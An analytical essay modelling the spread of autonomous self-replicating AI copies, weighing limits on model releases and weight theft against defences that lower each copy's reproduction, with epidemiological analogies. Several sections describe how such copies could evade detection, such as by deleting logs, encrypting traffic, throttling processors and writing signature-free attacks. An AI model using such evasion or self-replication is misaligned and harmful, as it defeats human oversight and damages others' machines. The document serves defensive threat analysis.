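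The conclusion can change completely if some introductions are more likely than others to become large. Suppose that copies of stolen private models have an R of 0.95 and all other copies have an R of 0.90. A cascade is about 150 times more likely to reach 1,000 copies at 0.95 than at 0.90. The 2 introductions a year that come from theft, a tenth of the total, would then account for about 94 per cent of expected large cascades, and protecting the weights would reduce that number more than all the other introduction limits together. But a large private model needs more powerful machines than a small open one. If that lowered the R of its copies below 0.90, theft would contribute very little to N.

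How long a restriction keeps an ability from becoming widely available depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. For replication, the gap in 2026 was short. By May, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B had matched GPT-5.4, released in March, in tests by Air and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favored the open model, because Qwen3.6-27B was copying its own fairly small file and could pass the copying to a second agent, whereas GPT-5.4 worked alone and had to install a much larger model. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of both.

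Suppose that open-weight models lag six months behind private ones, and that publishing a new private model's weights would cause 12 introductions a year. Keeping the weights private would prevent about 6 introductions before an open model with the same abilities started causing them anyway. A developer that restricts each new model can keep delaying public access to the newest abilities by six months, as long as the lag lasts.

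Nobody can recall a weight release. Everyone who downloads the file has a complete working model, and deleting it from a public library only stops new downloads from there. The time exposed in the formula for λ therefore has no fixed end. Introductions from older releases also add to those from newer ones. If each year's releases caused 12 introductions a year and people kept using the old models, the rate would reach 36 a year by the third year. People do move to newer models, so the real rate would grow more slowly, but restricting this year's private model doesn't reduce introductions from open models already in circulation.

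This makes testing before an open release especially important and difficult. OpenAI says that if it plans to release a model's weights, its tests should allow for outsiders retraining the model. It also treats any test result as a lower limit on what people may later get a model to do. If somebody discovers a year after an open release that a model can replicate reliably, the developer can warn people but can't withdraw the model.

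### Replication in the companies' own rules

In their published frameworks, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats the ability to replicate as enough, by itself, to hold back a model. Air and colleagues describe how each company arrived at this position, and the primary documents largely support their account.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not require them to be in place. Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. The checkpoint, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, covered software tasks that would take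 an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this ability as a step towards systems that might earn money and spend it on running copies of themselves.

Replication stopped being an ASL-3 threshold in 2024 and was only a checkpoint when version 3.0 of the policy dropped it in February 2026. Air and colleagues describe version 3.0 as removing it from the thresholds. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for replication. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave only general reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It gave no separate reason for leaving out the replication checkpoint.

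Until April 2025, OpenAI included replication in model autonomy, a broader category that it tracked and tested before releases. It then split up that category and moved replication to a list of research categories, for which it studies the threat and develops tests. OpenAI explained that the threat models were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Whether replication meets that last condition depends largely on R, because every cascade eventually ends by itself when R is below the critical point.

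According to Air and colleagues, replication therefore no longer holds up releases at OpenAI. That is true of replication alone, but OpenAI's research category excludes replication that relies on abilities it tracks in other categories. The agents that Air and colleagues tested copied themselves by hacking, which OpenAI tracks under cybersecurity. If a model reaches the "high" level in that category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it, so a model that spreads by breaking into computers could still be held back.

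The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a developer who defends only against threats it can describe in detail is bound to fail, particularly with autonomous replication. OpenAI's reason has also weakened since 2025, because researchers have tested the whole sequence of steps in the laboratory. But they still don't know what R would be on real networks, so the likely scale of the harm is nearly as uncertain as before. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

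Both companies' rules also take competitors into account, which is how φ enters them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It also commits to a delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It says it may pause in other circumstances too.

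The laws that Anthropic mentions deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have developers write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet such obligations, includes loss of control among its risk tiers, and uncontrolled copies would fit there. A published framework makes it easier for outsiders to check a developer's promises, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who hold open weights.

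### The case against tight limits

Restricting a model's release may deprive defenders of tools they need. After the break-in at his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", Common Dreams reports. This concern deserves to be taken seriously because, at R = 0.95, a rise in R to about 0.957 would cancel the effect of the 40 per cent cut in N that a perfect restriction achieves in the example. If withholding a model left even slightly more machines vulnerable, it could increase the number of large cascades.

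Supporters of restriction can reply that a general release also equips attackers, and that access tiers let a developer supply defenders first. But tiers mostly help organisations with the staff to apply for access and use it. The owner of a neglected server, a likely place for an uncontrolled copy to run, probably has no such staff.

Restrictions also deprive many harmless users of a useful model. In the example, a million users account for 4 introductions a year, so withholding the model from all of them sacrifices 250,000 user-years of access for each introduction prevented. At R = 0.95, only about one introduction in 660 becomes a large cascade, so preventing one large cascade sacrifices roughly 165 million user-years. At R = 1.1, the figure is about 1.4 million. The case for withholding a model from everyone is therefore much stronger if R is above the critical point, but removing the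 same introductions through identity checks usually burdens harmless users less.

Another objection is that keeping models private concentrates power in a few companies. Transformer warns that an employee with privileged access could remove a model's safeguards and direct it to carry out a major cyberattack. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says developers should limit what every insider, including the chief executive, can do with models once those models can automate research. A developer can partly address the objection by keeping the weights private but offering the model to many people as a hosted service, though the company would still decide who may use the service and on what terms.

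Finally, a company that restricts its models when others don't may fall behind. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research. This is a strong argument against a long pause by a single company, but a weaker one against measures such as better sandboxes and weight security, which reduce introductions while the company keeps working. Even a restriction that lasts only until open-weight models catch up can be worthwhile if defenders use the delay to lower R.

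## Lowering each copy's reproduction

Defenders can lower R by cutting the number of machines a copy tries each day, the share of tries that succeed, or the time the copy keeps running. The effects multiply, so modest cuts to all three can bring R below one. Reaching enough of the world's machines is hard. Earlier worms spread through computers whose owners had not installed an available patch, and some infections remained for years after the botnet they belonged to was gone.

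### Three factors

For comparing defences, it helps to split R as follows:

R = attempts per day × chance that an attempt yields a working copy × days until removal.

The first and last factors together give the number of machines a copy tries. The middle factor covers whether a machine is suitable and whether the copying works.

In an invented example, a copy makes 10 attempts a day, 1.2 per cent of them succeed, and somebody removes it after 10 days on average. R is then 10 × 0.012 × 10, or 1.2. If defenders cut each factor by 10 per cent, R falls to 9 × 0.0108 × 9, or 0.87. Cutting each by 6 per cent would be just enough to bring R below 1. With 10,000 introductions a year and Poisson-distributed offspring, the 10 per cent cuts would lower N from about 3,100 large cascades a year to about one every 350 years.

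That last result is too optimistic if some copies run much longer than others. If a copy faces the same chance of removal every day, regardless of how long it has run, its number of successors follows a geometric distribution (the k = 1 case from the comparison of strategies). The same three cuts would then lower N from about 1,700 a year to one every five years.

### Patching and segmentation

Patching a flaw can reduce a conventional worm's chance of success on a machine to zero, but owners are slow to do it. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in about 14 hours through a documented flaw in Microsoft's web server software. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that it took 16 days for most hosts to fix the flaw, and that thousands had not done so after six weeks. Patching was little better several years later. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*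 (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that a few months after Microsoft released a patch against Conficker, a Windows worm, a third of machines still lacked the patch.

A single patch does less against a worm that devises its own attacks than against a conventional worm. Suppose there are five flaws, each present on 1 per cent of machines independently of the others. A conventional worm built for one of them can enter 1 per cent of machines, and a patch that everyone installs stops it. A worm that can use all five can enter 4.9 per cent of machines. The same patch reduces this to 3.9 per cent, so the worm's R falls by only about a fifth.

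Some weaknesses that let a worm into a machine cannot be fixed with a patch. In one run, the worm built by Guan and colleagues entered machines through reused passwords, weak service permissions and an industrial controller that required no login. Owners have to find such mistakes themselves, and Guan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to find them before a worm does. They also expect adaptive worms to exploit newly published flaws within hours, while many organisations are still testing the patch.

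Patching is still worthwhile, because most real attacks use known flaws and configuration mistakes rather than unpublished flaws. In the example, an organisation can shut out the conventional worm with a single patch, but it has to fix all five flaws to shut out the other worm.

Network segmentation limits a copy's attempts to spread by allowing each machine to contact only the machines it needs. Guan and colleagues tested a worst case, a network in which every machine could reach every other. Dividing its 33 machines into three separate groups of 11 would leave a copy with 10 possible targets instead of 32. This helps less if a copy has time to try only five machines before somebody removes it, since 10 targets are still more than it can try. An administrator's laptop with access to all three groups would reconnect them, unless each machine checks the user's identity and permissions at every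 request (a design called zero trust).

### Default passwords and device law

The Mirai botnet of 2016 spread mainly through weak factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) describes how each infected device contacted random internet addresses. When it found a device that accepted remote logins, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If the device used one pair on the list and all pairs were equally likely, each visit had about a 16 per cent chance of success. Mirai could spread despite many failures because it made so many attempts. It infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes early on.

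Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again. The number of infected devices settled at 200,000 to 300,000, then peaked at 600,000 in November, after someone added an exploit for home routers to a later version. An attack that month took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. Prompt patching in Europe soon ended most of the new infections there.

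Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected devices since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Manufacturers must also publish a way to report security flaws and state the minimum time they will supply security updates, though the law doesn't set how long that must be. The law excludes ordinary desktop and laptop computers, so it affects cheap household devices more than machines that could run a large model.

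The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of hardware and software. It entered into force in December 2024. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. New products must then have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must normally supply security updates for at least five years.

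Neither law replaces the insecure devices people already own. If owners replace an eighth of their remaining old devices each year, about two-thirds will still be in use after three years. British and European law also can't require manufacturers to sell the safer products in other countries, though manufacturers may decide to sell the same product everywhere. In September 2016, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5 per cent of Mirai infections.

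### Capping contacts

Network operators can also limit infection attempts without knowing which machines are infected. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposes capping how many different addresses a machine may contact over a long period, such as a month. A machine that reaches the cap goes offline for a thorough check. The cap limits total attempts, which is attempts per day multiplied by days until removal, so a worm can't evade it by working slowly.

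The cap should be low enough to keep R below 1. Code Red scanned addresses at random, and about 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so on average one scan in 11,930 reached one. If no infected machine could make more than 11,930 scans, R would be at most 1 and the worm would eventually die out.

At a cap of 10,000, R is about 0.84. Sellke and colleagues calculated that an outbreak starting from ten infected machines would stay below 360 machines in total with a probability of 0.99. They used the Borel distribution, extended to several starting machines, and 1,000 simulations agreed closely with it. A cap of 5,000 would keep the total to 27 or fewer with a probability of 0.95.

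Such caps would have interrupted very little ordinary work at the time. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of these, 97 per cent contacted fewer than 100 addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so none would have reached a cap of 5,000. Modern computers contact many more addresses in normal use.

The cap could be generous because Code Red chose its targets at random, but an AI copy could choose better ones. If one machine in 80 is suitable and copying succeeds on a third of those, as in the earlier estimate of R, one attempt in 240 succeeds and the cap has to be below 240. If the copy obtains a list of suitable servers and succeeds on one attempt in three, the cap has to be below three, and a limit that low would make ordinary internet use impossible.

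Gaps in coverage are another serious weakness. Sellke and colleagues accept that their scheme may need universal deployment to be most effective. A machine infected with Code Red would find about 72 vulnerable machines in a day at ten scans a second. If 95 per cent of machines had a cap of 10,000 scans and the rest ran uncapped for a day, the average R would be 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 72, or about 4.4, and the uncapped 5 per cent would produce most of the spread.

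### How quickly defenders must react

Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm like Code Red after it had started spreading. In blacklisting, networks block all traffic from a machine once it is identified as infected. In content filtering, they block any traffic that contains the worm's known signature, whichever machine it comes from. When every network took part, they had to react in less than 20 minutes with blacklisting, or within two hours with content filtering, to keep infections below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines.

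The 20-minute limit follows from the formula for R. A machine that makes ten probes a second and needs an average of 11,930 probes to find a victim takes 1,193 seconds, or just under 20 minutes. Blocking the machine sooner keeps R below 1. Filtering allows more time because one signature stops every copy at once.

An AI worm could take this advantage away from defenders by writing a different attack for each target, leaving no common signature. Moore and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, filtering a constantly changing worm could work no better than blacklisting. But the experimental AI worm was far slower than Code Red. Each target required hundreds of calls to the language model, and the worm took about five days to reach half of the test network. If a copy needs two days to produce a successor, defenders have two days to block it instead of 20 minutes.

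Slow copying also makes partial coverage more useful. In one of the simulations, filters on the 100 best-connected networks covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, but a worm making 100 probes a second still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines. Without filters, each infected machine would have found about 720 victims in a day, so the 0.3 per cent of paths left open would allow about two, enough to keep R above 1. If a copy would otherwise make only two successors, blocking a little over half of its paths brings R below 1.

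The location of the filters made a large difference. At Code Red's original speed and with a reaction time of two hours, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when filters were placed around the customers of 75 per cent of networks. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because so much of other networks' traffic passes through those providers.

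### Finding and removing copies

Defenders have time to notice an AI copy being transferred because the file is large. Sending 100 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. A running copy also uses a lot of memory and keeps processors busy for long periods, which raises the electricity bill and slows the computer owner's work.

The worm built by Guan and colleagues also left other signs. Infected machines sent regular messages over unusual ports, added new login keys and used the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. A worm built to hide could conceal such signs by deleting logs, encrypting its messages or imitating normal traffic.

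Copies could also become less conspicuous by running smaller models or by downloading weights from a public library, as many developers do. Large downloads and busy processors are normal on a server built for AI. But hiding often slows a copy down. A copy that limits itself to a tenth of the processor's capacity makes roughly a tenth as many attempts per day, so the limit raises R only if the copy survives more than ten times as long.

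Removal can take much longer than detection. Conficker appeared in November 2008, and within months a group of companies and researchers had mostly cut it off from its controllers by taking over the web domains it used for instructions. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. Asghari and colleagues found that infections fell by a median of 37 per cent a year across 62 countries. If that rate held constant, an infected machine would stay infected for another two years on average.

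Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn infected customers and clean up their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how quickly Conficker declined. Two North American providers told them that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly infected, so its victims were apparently slower than average to replace their computers.

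Two years is probably too pessimistic for an AI copy on a busy server. Conficker was dormant by then, so internet providers may have seen little reason to pay for removing it. A copy that takes over expensive processors gives their owner a much stronger reason to remove it, but the owner of a television box that still plays films may notice nothing.

Conficker also depended on web domains that defenders could seize, a weakness that AI copies may lack because a copy with its own model needs no central server. But in Guan and colleagues' worm, weaker devices query machines that run the model, so removing one of those machines would cut off the devices that rely on it unless they can find another.

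Faster removal lowers R much less if it doesn't reach neglected machines. Suppose owners remove 95 per cent of copies after two days, and the other 5 per cent last 200 days. The average lifetime is then 11.9 days. Halving the lifetime of copies on well-managed machines would lower R by 8 per cent, while halving it on neglected machines would lower R by 42 per cent.

Internet providers may be able to reach many of these owners at once. In September 2016, 100 networks contained almost 79 per cent of Mirai infections. Over the next five months, infections fell by 98.5 per cent at Telefónica Colombia and by 90 per cent at the Vietnamese operator VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues think the operators may have intervened. But infections at Telefónica de Argentina rose about 35-fold from a small base.

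### Controls on computing power

Copies can also spread by renting computers or hijacking cloud accounts, and compute controls make both harder. Suppose R is 1.2, of which 0.3 comes from rented machines, 0.3 from hijacked cloud accounts and 0.6 from computers that copies break into. Identity checks that stop all the renting would lower R to 0.9. But if copies then spent more time on the other two routes and made up half of the loss, R would be 1.05, and the checks alone would not keep it below 1.

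In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American providers of cloud infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report some foreign customers' training of large AI models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. The identity checks are based on an earlier order, from 2021, but the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

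Even a final rule wouldn't stop a person from renting machines under a real name to launch copies, or paying somebody else to rent them, because a valid identity doesn't reveal what the customer intends. Copies could also rent from providers outside American control. The rule's main benefits would be stopping copies that try to open accounts by themselves and helping investigators find the people behind the others.

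Identity checks don't stop hijacked accounts, because those accounts belong to real customers. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use cloud login details found on infected machines, but they warn that a future worm could. Providers can look for unusual behaviour, such as a small shop's account starting dozens of graphics processors. They can also keep limits on new purchases low until the customer confirms the purchases. Such limits reduce the damage even when the provider takes a day to notice the theft.

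Public model libraries could require an account for large downloads, or limit how many times one account can download the same model. These restrictions can't stop a copy from passing on its own weights, but they would force more copies to transfer them between machines, which is slower and gives network monitors more to detect.

None of these controls applies to a company's own server after a copy has broken in, or to a group of television boxes in people's homes. Guan and colleagues say their worm spreads on stolen computing power at no further cost to the attacker. In the example, stopping both cloud routes would lower R from 1.2 to 0.6 if copies could not compensate. If the cloud routes together contributed only 0.1, stopping them would lower R only to 1.1. Compute controls are therefore most useful while copies need powerful rented machines, and become less useful as models get smaller.

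### Costs, delays and signs of failure

The times in the table are rough judgements and assume that the people responsible decide to act. If a law has to be passed first, the delay can be years longer.

| Measure | Who pays | Time to take effect | How evenly it reaches hosts | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Software makers and machine owners | Days to months | Well-run organisations first, neglected machines last | Copies still enter through flaws with old patches |
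| Secure default settings | Manufacturers, then buyers | Years, as people replace devices | Best in countries that regulate | Recently made devices appear among the infected |
| Segmentation and stricter logins | The organisation that owns the network | Months | Mostly large organisations with security staff | One break-in leads to copies in several segments |
| Caps on contacts | Network operators, and users with busy machines | Weeks after installation | Only networks that install them | Copies succeed with fewer contacts than the cap allows |
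| Blocking and filtering | Internet providers | Minutes to days after an alert | Widely, if the best-connected providers take part | Most blocked copies have already made successors |
| Removal | Owners, security firms and internet providers | Hours to years | Very unevenly | Copies are older when removed, or soon return |
| Cloud identity checks | Cloud providers and honest customers | Months after a rule is final | Providers under that rule | Copies turn up on verified or hijacked accounts |
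| Monitoring for stolen accounts | Cloud providers | Minutes to days | Large providers first | Customers discover thefts from their bills |
| Limits on model downloads | Model libraries and their users | Days | One library at a time | New copies get the same weights elsewhere |

For many of these measures, whoever carries them out gets only a small part of the benefit. The owner of an infected server may spend a day repairing it and mainly protect strangers. This helps explain why warnings alone achieved so little against Conficker, and why device laws place the duty on manufacturers. Internet providers have a similar problem, since a provider that pays to clean up its customers' machines also protects every other network.

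Differences between countries can also persist for reasons that have little to do with security policy. At Conficker's peak, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low rates, after Asghari and colleagues adjusted for general technological development. They note that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear losing access to it. A measure that depends on automatic updates will therefore fail to reach many of the machines most likely to be infected.

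### Better models against fixed defences

A better model can raise all three factors in R. Copies that run faster can make more attempts per day. More skilled copies succeed more often and may hide well enough to survive longer. A smaller model with the same skill can also run on more machines. Laboratory success rates have already risen steeply.

If each factor rises by 10 per cent every six months, R rises by 33 per cent over the same period. If defences stayed the same, an R of 0.5 would pass 1 after about 15 months. Defenders would have to cut R by a quarter every six months to keep it constant.

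Some defences depend less on the model's skill than others. A copy can't log in to a service that its owner has switched off, and it can't run on a machine with too little memory, at least until a smaller model can do the same work. Caps on contacts are more sensitive to skill. If the chance that an attempt succeeds doubles, the highest cap that keeps R below 1 halves, so a cap that once worked can stop working even if every machine stays within it.

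Defenders also get better models, and real defences change over time. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their own worm to find and patch flaws, and automated testing could shorten the wait before an organisation installs an update. Neglected servers may not benefit from these tools, and a copy running on one could download a newer open-weight model and pass it on to the copies it makes.

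## What infectious disease control shows about the two strategies

Health authorities have used both strategies against measles, MERS and COVID-19, and the results broadly agree with the calculations for AI copies. When R is below 1, imported cases mostly start short chains of infection, but a modest rise in R can make the chains much longer. When R is well above 1, even a 90 per cent cut in importations usually delays an epidemic by only a few weeks. But a few countries kept COVID-19 out for long periods by making importations very rare and quickly ending the outbreaks that still occurred. Most of the evidence on travel restrictions comes from models fitted to real outbreaks, because governments usually change several measures at once.

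A person who catches MERS from a camel is a closer match for the introduction of a first AI copy than an imported case of measles is. A traveller with measles caught it from another person, so the case is an introduction for the country the traveller enters but part of an existing chain of transmission for the world as a whole.

### Measles before and after coverage fell

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, which means that no chain of infection there lasted 12 months. Travellers continued to bring the virus in. In *Measles — United States, January 1, 2020–March 28, 2024*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 338 cases in 92 chains. Of these, 62 were single cases, 10 had two cases and 20 had three or more, with 86 in the largest. If each chain began with one importation, the chain-size estimator gives an R of 1 − 92/338, or 0.73.

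Some patients infected far more people than others. If the number of people each patient infected had followed a Poisson distribution with a mean (R) of 0.73, about 48 per cent of chains would have stopped at one case, but 67 per cent did. The chance of any of the 92 chains reaching at least 86 cases would also have been only about 2 per cent. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and a dispersion parameter k of about 0.35 matches the share of chains that stopped at one case and raises that chance to about a quarter.

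*Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimates R for 2014 to 2016 as 0.79 from the share of imported cases, 0.83 from the sizes of outbreaks and 0.76 from the number of generations. Investigators with records of AI cascades could make the same comparison. A large disagreement between the estimates would suggest that they were missing small cascades or misclassifying introductions.

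Border checks contributed little to keeping chains of measles transmission short in the United States. *Measles — United States, January 1–May 23, 2014* reports 45 importations, of which 40 involved US travellers coming home, and a country can hardly refuse entry to its own residents. Vaccination kept R below 1. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) says that stopping measles requires at least 95 per cent of people in every community to have two doses of vaccine.

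Measles vaccination coverage among American kindergarten children fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026). R depends on the share of people who are unprotected, so even a small fall in coverage can raise it considerably. Two doses protect about 97 per cent of recipients, so the unprotected share of these children rose from 7.7 to 10.4 per cent, an increase of 35 per cent. If the same change had happened across the whole population, and everyone mixed evenly, R would have risen from 0.73 to 0.99.

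The real change was less even, with most older people still protected and some communities having much lower coverage than the average. By 30 May 2025 the CDC had confirmed 1,088 cases that year, and *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* links nearly all of them to undervaccinated communities in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma. The country had 2,289 cases in all of 2025, according to *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026), and 5,412 in 2026 by 12 November. On 17 November PAHO withdrew the country's elimination status because the same viral lineage had circulated for at least 12 months.

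A lineage that lasts a year doesn't prove that R is above 1. If measles takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, a year is 26 generations. About 7 per cent of chains would last that long at R = 1, assuming the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. Importations probably rose as well, since there were about 4.5 times as many confirmed cases across the Americas as a year earlier. But more importations alone would mainly have produced more short chains, whereas 96 per cent of the American cases in 2026 belonged to outbreaks.

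Canada had lost its measles elimination status a year before. CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* reports that the country's outbreak began with international travel in October 2024 and accounted for all but 157 of the more than 5,000 cases Canada had recorded in 2025 by late October. Stopping 90% of importations would have prevented this outbreak only if the one that started it was among those stopped. In November 2025, six other countries in the Americas had active outbreaks. PAHO said that imported cases had triggered most of these outbreaks, but that not all of the countries had sustained transmission.

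The arithmetic of coverage also applies to computers. If the share of machines secure against a worm falls from 95 to 92.5 per cent, the vulnerable share rises by half. R also rises by half if the worm picks its targets at random.

### MERS in hospitals and outside them

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a disease that people catch from camels and can pass to one another, especially in hospitals. In *Unraveling the drivers of MERS-CoV transmission*, Cauchemez and colleagues (2016) studied 681 cases in Saudi Arabia between January 2013 and July 2014. Records often didn't show who had infected whom, so the researchers inferred the routes statistically. They estimated that 12 per cent of patients caught the virus from the animal reservoir, 60 per cent from someone in the same cluster, 23 per cent from elsewhere in their region and 5 per cent from another region.

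R averaged 0.45 at the start of a cluster, but it varied widely and was above 1 in 12 per cent of clusters. The chain-size estimator gives an R of 0.88, because only 12 per cent of cases were introductions. The two estimates probably differ because a few clusters with a high R produced many of the cases, and because the chain-size estimate also includes spread between clusters.

The choice between the two estimates of R could change which strategy looks better. In the comparison by Mummah and colleagues, a small percentage cut in introductions prevents more cases than an equal cut in transmission between people when R is below 0.5. An R of 0.45 would therefore slightly favour measures aimed at camels. At 0.88, a 1 per cent cut in transmission between people would prevent about seven times as many cases as a 1 per cent cut in introductions. The higher estimate is the better guide to total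 cases because it gives more weight to the clusters where most cases occurred. Similarly, someone who gave a failed launch as much weight as a large cascade when averaging R across AI incidents could choose the wrong strategy.

Much of the variation in R comes from where the virus is spreading. *The global spread of Middle East respiratory syndrome* collects published estimates of R, which range from 0.32 to 1.3 in general but from 2 to 6.7 in hospitals, with some as high as 19.3. For South Korea, where the virus spread mostly in healthcare settings, *The transmission dynamics of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome coronavirus* gives a mean of 8.59, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 28, so the estimate is very uncertain. AI copies could similarly reproduce more in poorly defended groups of powerful servers, and hardening those servers could lower R more than spreading the same effort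 across all machines.

Cauchemez and colleagues also found that R fell by about half, on average, after a cluster reached ten cases, probably because hospitals recognised the outbreak and began isolating patients. A cluster that began with an R of 1.5 would then have dropped to about 0.8 and eventually died out. A response that starts after ten cases is too late to prevent the first few infections, but it can still prevent nearly all cascades of 1,000 cases.

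Vaccinating camels would reduce introductions at their source. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* simulates such programmes but can't estimate how many human cases they would prevent, because nobody has established how the risk to people depends on the number of infected camels. Similarly, AI developers can count agents that break out of a test environment but don't know how many breakouts would lead to a copy.

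### Why border controls buy only a short delay

COVID-19 and pandemic influenza had an R well above 1 when they arrived in most countries. Scalia Tomba and Wallinga (2008), in *A simple explanation for the low impact of border control*, explained why reducing importations does little in that situation. Suppose an epidemic abroad grows exponentially at a rate r, so that infected travellers arrive at a rate proportional to e^(rt). Border controls that let through a fraction c of them reduce the rate to c·e^(rt). This equals e^(r(t−D)), where

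D = ln(1/c) / r.

The country therefore receives the same growing stream of infected travellers, but D days later. Each halving of importations lengthens this delay by the time the epidemic abroad takes to double.

For influenza with an R of 2, stopping 90 per cent of imported cases delays the epidemic by an average of 11.5 days, stopping 99 per cent by 23 days, and stopping 99.9 per cent by 35 days. These figures from Scalia Tomba and Wallinga appear in a review by Mateus, Otete and colleagues (2014), *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*. Each tenfold reduction in imported cases adds about 11.5 days, although each is presumably much harder to achieve than the one before.

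The 2009 influenza pandemic provides a partial check on the formula. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent after the international alert. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) simulated the pandemic with and without this fall, using a model calibrated to the dates when the virus reached each country. In the simulation, the fall delayed the virus's arrival elsewhere by less than three days on average, and a 90 per cent fall would have delayed it by about two weeks. Their values for R and the length of infection imply growth of about 18 per cent a day. At that rate, the formula gives delays of 2.8 and 12.6 days. The formula and the simulation agree well, but both are models, and nobody observed what would have happened with normal air traffic.

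Mateus and colleagues found similar results across 23 studies, 19 of which were mathematical models. Travel restrictions reduced new cases by less than 3 per cent and delayed epidemics by a few days to four months. They found no evidence that the restrictions could contain influenza within a defined area.

Lowering R delays an epidemic more than cutting travel does, because it slows growth. Caley and colleagues calculated the delay when 400 people a day leave the country where a pandemic began. Another country's epidemic started after a median of 17 days if R was 3.5 and 57 days if R was 1.5. At R = 1.5, cutting the number of travellers to 100 a day increased the delay only from 57 to 66 days.

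The delay formula is less discouraging for AI releases. Infected travellers come from an epidemic that may double every few days, whereas introductions of AI copies come from developers and users. If introductions double every six months, as in the earlier illustration, a 90 per cent cut delays them by about 20 months. This works only until a cascade takes off. Preventing introductions then achieves almost nothing, because a population of copies that doubles every few days soon produces far more copies than new introductions do. *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (2025) similarly explains that travel restrictions do little once the original epidemic is noticeable, because infections that have already crossed the border are by then multiplying on their own.

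### Combining the two against COVID-19

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped travel out of Wuhan, the site of the first large outbreak of COVID-19. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, estimated the effect by simulating more than 3,200 local populations linked by flights and ground travel. They fitted R to infections that other countries had detected in travellers from China and got 2.57, with infections doubling every 4.2 days.

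The Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days, because the virus had already reached several other cities. It worked better abroad at first, cutting the cases other countries imported from mainland China by 77 per cent in early February. Before the ban, about 86 per cent of those cases came from Wuhan. Within a few weeks, exported cases were rising again, with Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen as the largest sources. Similarly, controls on the developer that causes most introductions lose much of their value when other sources are growing.

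Chinazzi and colleagues then simulated cuts of 40 and 90 per cent in travel to and from mainland China, with and without lower transmission there. The table gives the number of cases that other countries would import each day by 1 March.

| Cut in travel | Transmission unchanged | Transmission 25 per cent lower |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 | 26 |
| 90% | 35 | 5 |

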